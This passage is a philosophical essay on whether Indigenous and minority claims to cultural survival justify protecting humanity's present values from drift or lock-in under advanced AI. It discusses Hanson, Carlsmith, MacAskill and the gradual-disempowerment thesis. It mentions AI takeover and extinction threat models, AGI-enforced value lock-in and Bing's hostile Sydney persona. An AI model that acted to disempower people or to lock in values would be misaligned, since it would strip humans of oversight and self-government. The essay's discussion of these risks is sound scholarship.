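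Another question is who within a people holds the control. The Spinoff quotes a Māori commentator, Shedlock, who considers individual ownership of data a very Pākehā (European New Zealander) idea, since information about a family or tribe belongs to the whole group. A researcher named Keegan wants three tribes, instead of his university, to act as guardians of his separate Māori voice model. Such rules are external protections in Kymlicka's sense as long as they bind companies, but they would become internal restrictions if tribal authorities used them to stop a member from singing her family's songs in a way the authorities disliked.

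### What Indigenous bodies ask for

Indigenous researchers took up these questions before chatbots were common. *Indigenous protocol and artificial intelligence position paper* (Lewis, Abdilla and colleagues, 2020) has many authors, including two people from Te Hiku. It grew out of 20 months of discussion among people from New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific, according to Davidson (2020). Lewis and colleagues use "protocol" to mean guidelines for starting and keeping up relationships, including with beings that are not human, and they deliberately avoid offering a single Indigenous view (University of Oregon's *Indigenous Protocol and AI*). Protocol in this sense is closer to Whyte's responsibilities to wild rice than to a privacy policy. They therefore ask what people and machines might owe each other, as well as who owns the data.

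Statements from the United Nations since then mostly balance hopes against risks. In a message for the International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples, UNESCO's Director-General said that AI could improve the transmission of ancestral knowledge, and called for safeguards (UNESCO, 2025). UN Secretary-General António Guterres wrote for the same day that AI could help preserve endangered languages but might misrepresent cultures, and asked for Indigenous peoples' "meaningful participation". An opinion piece that the United Nations (2026) published in September gives an example of misrepresentation. Someone who asks an AI for a picture of Indigenous people will probably get feathered headpieces and beadwork, whichever of the thousands of Indigenous peoples they meant.

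Indigenous organizations tend to ask for more than participation. In July 2026 the UN's Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples held a panel on AI, where the Asia Indigenous Peoples Pact, in its statement *EMRIP19 Agenda Item 8* (2026), asked for guidance that respects self-determination and Indigenous data sovereignty, meaning a people's authority over data about itself. The Pact said that AI "should not become another tool of digital colonization". The September opinion piece also calls for authority over data, languages, knowledge and cultural materials, according to United Nations University's *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples* (2026). A company could meet a demand for participation by inviting a few elders to comment on a product it had already decided to release, but respecting a people's authority would require it to accept a refusal.

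The claim to authority rests on the same grounds as the claim to control schools, but it is harder to enforce. The UN Declaration addresses states, and a state can hand over a school. The New Zealand government doesn't own ChatGPT, and can't remove Māori from a model that learned it from public websites. Te Hiku can refuse a company because it holds recordings the company lacks. For a language with few fluent speakers left, like Haida, a lot depends on who makes the recordings in the next few years and on what terms.

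## Does the claim license protecting present values from drift under advanced AI?

The Haida know who their grandchildren are and can name the outsiders who want their recordings. Someone who fears that advanced AI will change a whole civilization's values may be unable to identify either the descendants or the outsiders. People describe three different cases as losing our values. Companies' AI systems may take over part of the raising of human children. Children may also grow up in a world that AI has changed so much that they freely come to want different things. Or AI systems may end up doing most of what people now do, and carry on a civilization of their own. The reasons for letting a people shape its descendants apply much more strongly to some of these cases than to others.

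### Hanson on drift and descendants

The American economist Robin Hanson thinks that modern culture is going wrong, and also that people should let AI systems develop their own values. He blames what he calls cultural drift, which is narrower than value drift. Many societies once competed, and those whose norms served them badly tended to lose out. In *Four Culture Fixes*, Hanson says that three hundred years ago the world's large cultures varied a great deal, faced strong selection and changed slowly. He says they now vary less and change faster, and that little eliminates harmful norms. He thinks falling birth rates are one result. Unless human-level AI arrives soon, he expects fast-growing religious groups such as the Amish to replace today's dominant civilization, and democracy, gender equality and open inquiry might disappear with it for a while.

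As one remedy, Hanson considers founding insular communities that have many children and keep these features, as the Amish keep theirs. This is a survival claim on behalf of liberal modernity. He concedes that few people seem interested in such insularity. Keeping children away from outsiders would also be an odd way to preserve open inquiry.

Hanson's view gives little support for freezing today's values as a whole, though, since he thinks drift has produced many of them. In a passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he writes that he now sees his culture as broken and can't stay loyal to its "key norms and status markers".

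Robin Hanson is much more relaxed about AI. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that future AIs are "literally our descendants". He defines a person's genes as anything in her that encodes her own behaviour and that of her descendants. By this definition, he says, most human genes have been in culture, not DNA, for at least ten thousand years. He argues that developers are giving AIs human tendencies such as laughter, friendship, law and liberty, and that AIs that build better AIs will tend to pass these on. He compares people who would stop this to people on Earth who would ban space settlement because the settlers might one day outnumber them.

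In *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, Hanson also argues that values have changed faster whenever human capacities grew faster. He says people who live through rapid growth therefore see more change in their own lifetimes and come to dislike the values of younger, more powerful generations. He sees fear of AI as an extreme form of this dislike.

Hanson (2025) later used the same idea in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He paraphrases them as arguing that we can learn little from a mind's training about what it will want once it is powerful, so powerful AIs will probably want strange things and kill us to get them. He objects that this argument would apply equally to any descendants who change through training or selection, including human ones.

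The objection works better against someone who fears only that the future will be strange than against someone who fears being killed. Human generations have changed a great deal without exterminating their parents, partly because the young depend on the old for years and need the same food and air. The right not to be killed also doesn't depend on a claim to cultural survival, since it would hold even against killers who shared all our values.

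The American philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts part of Hanson's challenge but draws the opposite lesson. His essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024) discusses how agents with different values should treat one another as people get closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Carlsmith replies that if human values would drift, even without AI, until the future held nothing that people now care about, then anyone who cares about the future would have a reason to control it more tightly. If he is right, Hanson's comparison could make people more worried about their grandchildren's values instead of less worried about AI.

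Carlsmith finds this conclusion uncomfortable. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, he describes how "deep atheism", his name for a fundamental mistrust of nature and bare intelligence, can lead people to want extreme control over the universe. He notes that in Yudkowsky's story the humans want such control as much as the AIs do. Another essay in the series discusses C. S. Lewis's warning, in *The Abolition of Man*, that a generation able to engineer its descendants' values would hold power over all later generations. Lewis thought only belief in an objective moral law could keep this power from becoming tyranny. Carlsmith doubts that, but he agrees that people can be tyrants towards the future.

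### When culture no longer needs people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, are more concerned with whether people will keep much influence over their own societies than with which values AI systems will have. Ideas and customs spread when someone copies them, and until now only people could copy them. A custom that ruined the people who practised it therefore tended to die out with them. Nobody designed this safeguard, and it has always worked badly, but it limited how harmful a culture could become.

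AI systems can write, recommend and discuss songs, so an idea may come to spread because machines reproduce it easily. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. Models from other companies now take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

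This can go further without anyone planning it. Companies adopt AI because it is cheaper, states because their rivals do, and lonely people because it is patient with them. Kulveit and colleagues expect people who abstain to be increasingly left out of cultural life. States might also have less reason to listen to citizens if their tax revenue came from AI profits instead of wages.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this account and a similar one, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The assumption matters because the argument depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in nearly every role. If progress stalled while people still did most of the teaching and writing, the old safeguard would remain. The forecast is also hard to check against history, since nobody has seen a culture that could do without people.

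### Is humanity like a colonized people?

Kulveit and colleagues compare humanity's possible future with the position of Indigenous peoples in North America today. Indigenous artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, and their cultures are in some ways more vibrant, yet they remain marginal within modern states. Human culture might likewise flourish while machines produce most of what people read and watch, and while people lose the ability to steer that culture.

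The comparison relies on Patten's distinction between how much a people creates and how much it controls. But it leaves out why Indigenous peoples became marginal. Governments took their land and their children, whereas in this scenario people would give up their influence through choices that each seemed sensible. It also treats a smaller share of influence as the main loss, and many Indigenous writers would disagree. For Vizenor, a people that tells its own stories practises survivance even if few people listen. Whyte's idea of collective continuance fits the scenario better because it concerns whether a people can still decide for itself how to adapt.

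Other writers call AI a colonizer but have a different victim in mind. King (2026), writing for an Indigenous land trust in *AI is Anti-Indigenous*, describes AI as a new colonial force acting on Indigenous communities and on humanity as a whole. She also denies that AI is intelligent or conscious and criticizes companies for using such words to win trust, so the colonizer in her account is presumably the industry. Lobo, in *The Silicon Conquistadors*, similarly connects colonial power with the advantage of holding more data. The Stanford Humanities Center reports that Rangi Matamua, a Māori professor, once asked whether AI is "the new colonizer for Indigenous peoples".

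In his "second species" argument, Carlsmith describes AGIs as a different kind of newcomer, a second advanced species on earth that would be more powerful than people. He thinks this is frightening enough to make us careful, though he says the logic is far from airtight. A critic could add that colonizers sought land and labour, while an AI system might seek neither. Hanson rejects the picture altogether because he sees AIs as descendants who do not exist yet, rather than a rival people. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he warns instead that frightened humans may effectively enslave digital minds and prevent them from forming cultures with their own norms.

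These comparisons differ on who the outsider is. If it is a company, a people can demand of it what they would demand of a government. If it is a new species, people need to protect themselves from it, and that need doesn't depend on any theory of culture. If people have only drifted into dependence, there may be no outsider, and a survival claim could then be directed only at the people who made the choices.

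Humanity might be worse off than a colonized people in one respect. Fanon's colonial master wanted the slave's work, and workers who are needed can strike. A state that ran on AI would not need most people's work, so any rights it granted them would depend on its goodwill even more than the rights Coulthard warns against.

### Fixing values for good

The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill fears value lock-in, in a sense the opposite danger to drift. His 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* compares society to molten glass, still soft enough to shape but perhaps soon to set. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a blog post about the book, singles out three contentious claims behind this comparison: that society is unusually easy to change now, that people can deliberately shape future values, and that history tends to move from flexible periods to rigid ones.

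AGI makes the prospect more plausible, since software doesn't age and can be copied exactly. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it feasible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any values, and to build institutions that competently pursued them for millions of years, plausibly trillions. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, roughly how much better or worse it could still turn out, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. The possible causes he lists include AGI-enforced institutions, concentrated global power and the widespread design of new beings, though he is not very confident that any of these will happen.

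In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book, Hanson answers that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change all the time, and old software degrades. This is a fair point about existing institutions, but Finnveden and colleagues describe institutions built specifically to prevent such change.

Advanced AI might change what a survival claim can ask for. When Quebec's minister said that French should be there forever, he could only hope for this, because later Quebecers could repeal his laws. An AGI that ran schools, courts and police according to fixed instructions might provide the guarantee of survival that Habermas thought no state could give. Defenders of young people's freedom to choose would then have to rely on Habermas's moral point that people are entitled to reject what they inherit.

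### Children raised with a company's AI

The philosophers who defend or criticize survival claims were writing about human minorities, so conclusions about AI drawn from their work are extrapolations they might reject.

Their arguments are most useful where a few companies' AI systems help raise children. Suppose a Danish eight-year-old learns to read with a Californian company's AI tutor, does her homework with it and confides in it at bedtime. By the social lineage account, outsiders then control part of her upbringing that used to belong to Danish teachers and grandparents, even if the company has no opinion about Danish culture. That part may be small, since research has found that chatbots lean towards some values but has not shown that they change what a generation believes. But Danes shouldn't have to wait for proof of harm before asking for a say in how their children are taught,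 just as First Nations parents shouldn't have had to.

The same account gives an odd result in the United States. Many of the people who run the companies are Americans, so insiders still control how American children are shaped, although a few thousand employees make decisions affecting some seventy million of them. This is a milder version of Booth's authoritarian elite example. Americans who object therefore need a further principle, and the Indigenous claim to protection from domination supplies one, because you are wronged when people who don't answer to you shape your children, even if they share your culture. The claim to repair gives a civilization very little, because the companies have not taken over its schools by force.

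Kulveit and colleagues describe a situation that Patten never had to consider, in which nobody decides what children absorb. An AI tutor's influence might emerge from its training data and from competition for users, and even the company's own staff might not understand it. Neither outsiders nor members of the culture would be in control. Counting this as a loss seems most faithful to Patten's view, on which a culture continues because its members shape the next generation.

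Taylor's argument about goods that people can seek only together also applies here. Each family might prefer its children to learn mainly from people, yet buy an AI tutor because everyone else's child has one. A common rule for schools would give these parents what they want. Kymlicka would presumably count such a rule as an external protection if it bound the companies that make the tutors, for instance by requiring them to let schools inspect and change how a tutor teaches history.

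Neither he nor Habermas would let a government or a parent use the same power to keep a fifteen-year-old from reading about other religions. A school may choose a tutor that speaks Danish and knows Danish literature, but not one that lies about what Swedes believe. Kulveit and colleagues warn about giving the task to governments, because a state that decides which AI-made culture its citizens may see gains power over the people who are supposed to control it.

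### Descendants who freely want something else

By 2100, most people might no longer respect hard work, because machines do it, and might consider an AI companion a perfectly good best friend. Many people alive now would find this sad. But if those descendants grew up in families and schools that their own people ran, and could argue about the change and change course, the shift would resemble Quebec's Quiet Revolution.

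Patten's account gives present people no ground for preventing this drift, because the lineage continues. Kymlicka protects people's freedom to change the character of their culture, and Appiah would say that nobody may choose a way of life for later generations who haven't volunteered for it. The argument from self-government favors the descendants, since they will be the ones governing. The Indigenous argument from duty differs, because a Potawatomi woman might say that some obligations to water and rice bind her granddaughter whatever the granddaughter comes to want. That gives her a strong reason to teach those obligations, but not a right to make it impossible for her granddaughter to refuse them.

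Only Taylor's original essay gives much support to someone who wants to stop the change. If a state may treat the survival of French as a good for indefinite future generations, it might also be allowed to treat the dignity of work that way, and the rights to free speech and habeas corpus would not obviously prevent it. His later view, that Quebecers must keep redefining their identity, gives the state much less room to do this.

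Our own values also seem unlikely to be the right place to stop. Kulveit and colleagues remark that the modern Western idea of individual freedom as central to a good life would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many cultures for most of history. If any of those cultures had locked in its values, people now would not have the ones they want to protect.

It is hard to tell whether people have changed their values freely. A change that began with a chatbot's flattery in 2030 may look voluntary in 2100. Asking the people who hold the new values can't settle the question, because the flattery may have shaped how they judge it, just as a contented pupil's upbringing shapes her opinion of that upbringing. The conditions in which people form their values are easier to judge. Children need adults around them with different opinions, some contact with people who live differently, and institutions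 that they can later change. Present people can reasonably insist on those conditions, even though they are not entitled to choose the values that result.

Speed matters as well, because people need time to notice what a new technology is doing to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to developing antibodies, and fear that AI will speed up cultural change until societies can't learn to resist its harmful forms. Kymlicka's argument also gives adults a strong claim against losing, within a few years, the world in which they learned to make choices. Hanson doubts that clock time is what matters, rather than the number of events the creatures involved experience. He may be right about software that thinks a thousand times faster than we do, but children still take about eighteen years to grow up.

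### AI systems as heirs

Hanson's case for treating AI systems as descendants relies on too broad a definition of genes. By his definition, English colonists in Massachusetts carried some Wampanoag "genes" because they learned from the Wampanoag how to plant maize. But if the Wampanoag had then died out, nobody would say they had survived because the colonists still planted maize their way.

Appiah's example of an island of strangers paid to carry on a culture illustrates that people want their own descendants to carry on their culture. An AI that tells Haida stories in flawless Haida resembles those strangers, though the strangers are people and the AI is not. Likewise, people who hope humanity will last presumably hope for more than a good imitation of human conversation.

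However, Appiah's example shows what people want, not what makes a culture continue. Patten doesn't require shared ancestry, so if Quebecers moved to the island and raised the islanders, the islanders would count as successors. Hanson could therefore drop his definition of genes and say that people raise AI systems by training them on human writing and correcting their answers.

This version is better, but the upbringing would be very strange. AI systems learn from an enormous sample of text and from a company's corrections, and none of them has had parents or gone to school. They would have far more in common with each other than with any human. At most, they would begin a new lineage descended from ours.

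A culture can have several successors, so a civilization of AI systems alongside a human one would not in itself be a loss of human culture. Human culture would be lost if people no longer raised the next human generation, or if there were no next generation. Hanson's comparison with space settlers assumes that people still live on Earth.

Anyone who wants both to treat AI systems as heirs and to fix their values faces a dilemma, because whatever makes a system more like a descendant also weakens our claim to decide what it will care about. If an AI system has no point of view, it can store a culture but can't take one up, so it is more like an archive than a grandchild. If it has a point of view and values of its own, Habermas's objection applies to it too, and its makers have no more right than other parents to make refusal impossible.

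Others have considered what the successor would lose. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants under the ants' direction and never develop science. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, would give some control over the future even to AI systems that don't share his values, as he would to human children who don't. By contrast, a reply posted under Hanson's essay quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares today's AI systems with dogs because humans still decide which ones get made and select them for friendliness. On that comparison, it is hard to distinguish an heir bred for obedience from a domesticated animal.

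Barnett's comparison with children leaves out the difference between existing and possible beings. Once a child exists, her parents owe her a say in the world she will live in. But nobody wrongs a possible child by not having her, or a possible AI system by not building it. People may therefore decline to create successors more powerful than themselves, or create them slowly and in small numbers. They may also restrict AI systems that would otherwise be dangerous, as they restrict dangerous people. These permissions rest on self-protection and the freedom not to create, neither of which depends on AI systems being our descendants.

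Indigenous thinkers raise a further possibility when Lewis and colleagues ask what people and machines might owe one another as related beings. But AI systems could be a nation's relatives without being its heirs. In Whyte's terms, a nation that counted AI systems among its relations would still have failed to continue if it could no longer decide for itself how to live with them.

### Schools, competition and delay

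The arguments overlap more in the measures they support than in their reasons. The table shows what each would most plausibly imply if extended to a whole civilization.

| Argument | Control over the AI that teaches children | Many competing AI systems | Slower change | Fixing values for later generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Permits, within fundamental liberties | Permits, if it serves the shared goal | Permits | Forbids only what breaches those liberties |
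| Kymlicka | Permits, against outside companies | Favours, because it widens people's options | Favours, when change is sudden or forced | Forbids |
| Patten | Favours, if members hold the control | Helps only if members run some of them | Permits, if members keep more control | Gives no support |
| Indigenous self-government | Favours, for each people | Favours a people's own systems | Permits, for a people's own institutions | Gives no right to bind other peoples |
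| Habermas and Appiah | Permit, if children still meet other views | Favour | Permit | Forbid |

Competition between AI systems is the most disputed of these measures. Hanson trusts decentralized competition more than he trusts any central body, and thinks that a body strong enough to regulate competition between values might itself bring about the lock-in that MacAskill fears. Kulveit and colleagues see competition as part of the problem, because it pushes each company and state to replace people before its rivals do. Both could be right, since rivalry between AI systems might keep any one set of values from winning and still push people aside. Ten Californian tutors are better for the Danish eight-year-old than one because she can compare them, but they give Danes no control unless a Danish school can run one.

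Slowing down requires agreement between countries. Kulveit and colleagues admit that limits on AI would sacrifice some benefits, that a country which adopted them alone might lose influence to one that did not, and that such measures would mostly be stopgaps. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They suggest measuring it, for instance by tracking how much widely consumed content people, rather than AI, still make. Danes and Haida could usefully track the same thing in their own languages.

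Forethought's list of ways to improve the future includes slowing the intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves AI) and making explicitly temporary commitments. Quebec's overrides of the Canadian Charter expire after five years unless renewed. A rule about AI tutors could also expire, so that people who grew up with the tutors would decide whether to renew it.

The arguments come closest to permitting lock-in when it preserves people's power to change things. MacAskill's lock-in paradox is that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse and more complete lock-in of values. Free speech and regular elections are the obvious candidates, and Habermas's position seems to require something like them, since descendants can't say yes or no without them. But the exception has to stay narrow, because a constitution that also wrote in its authors' views about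 work, God or AI would keep later voters from rejecting those views.

### Whose values would be fixed?

Using the minorities' argument to lock in a whole civilization's present values would probably harm the minorities. A civilization doesn't have one set of values, so someone would have to choose which ones to keep, most likely a powerful government or the companies that build the AI systems. Their idea of human values would be unlikely to include the responsibilities to rice that Whyte describes or an Amish elder's view of pride.

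In 1920 Canada made attendance at residential and other designated schools compulsory for First Nations children, and many respectable Canadians thought that assimilating them was humane. If that generation had been able to fix its values and have AI enforce them, there would have been no Blue Quills occupation and no Truth and Reconciliation Commission. Indigenous peoples helped the majority's values to drift, and recovered some of their authority as a result.

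A more tolerant majority might still do harm. Suppose a well-meaning government instructed permanent AI-run courts to protect existing property titles for ever. That would settle every outstanding Indigenous land claim in favour of the current landholders and so, on Coulthard's view, make colonialism permanent.

Defenders of lock-in could reply that they would make permanent only a fair framework in which every culture could continue. This is the most attractive version of lock-in, and it resembles what Patten asks of a liberal state. But even a fair framework has to settle who counts as a people, how much a school may demand of a child and which old wrongs still need repair, and minorities and majorities now disagree about all of these. A permanent framework written without Indigenous nations would repeat the mistake that Turner finds in Kymlicka, and no one could correct it later.

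Delay can harm minorities too. Te Hiku Media wants better speech technology soon, while people who grew up speaking Māori can still correct its mistakes. A worldwide slowdown in AI development that the majority designed to protect its own way of life could stop that work, so it would need exceptions for peoples whose languages may not last until it ends.
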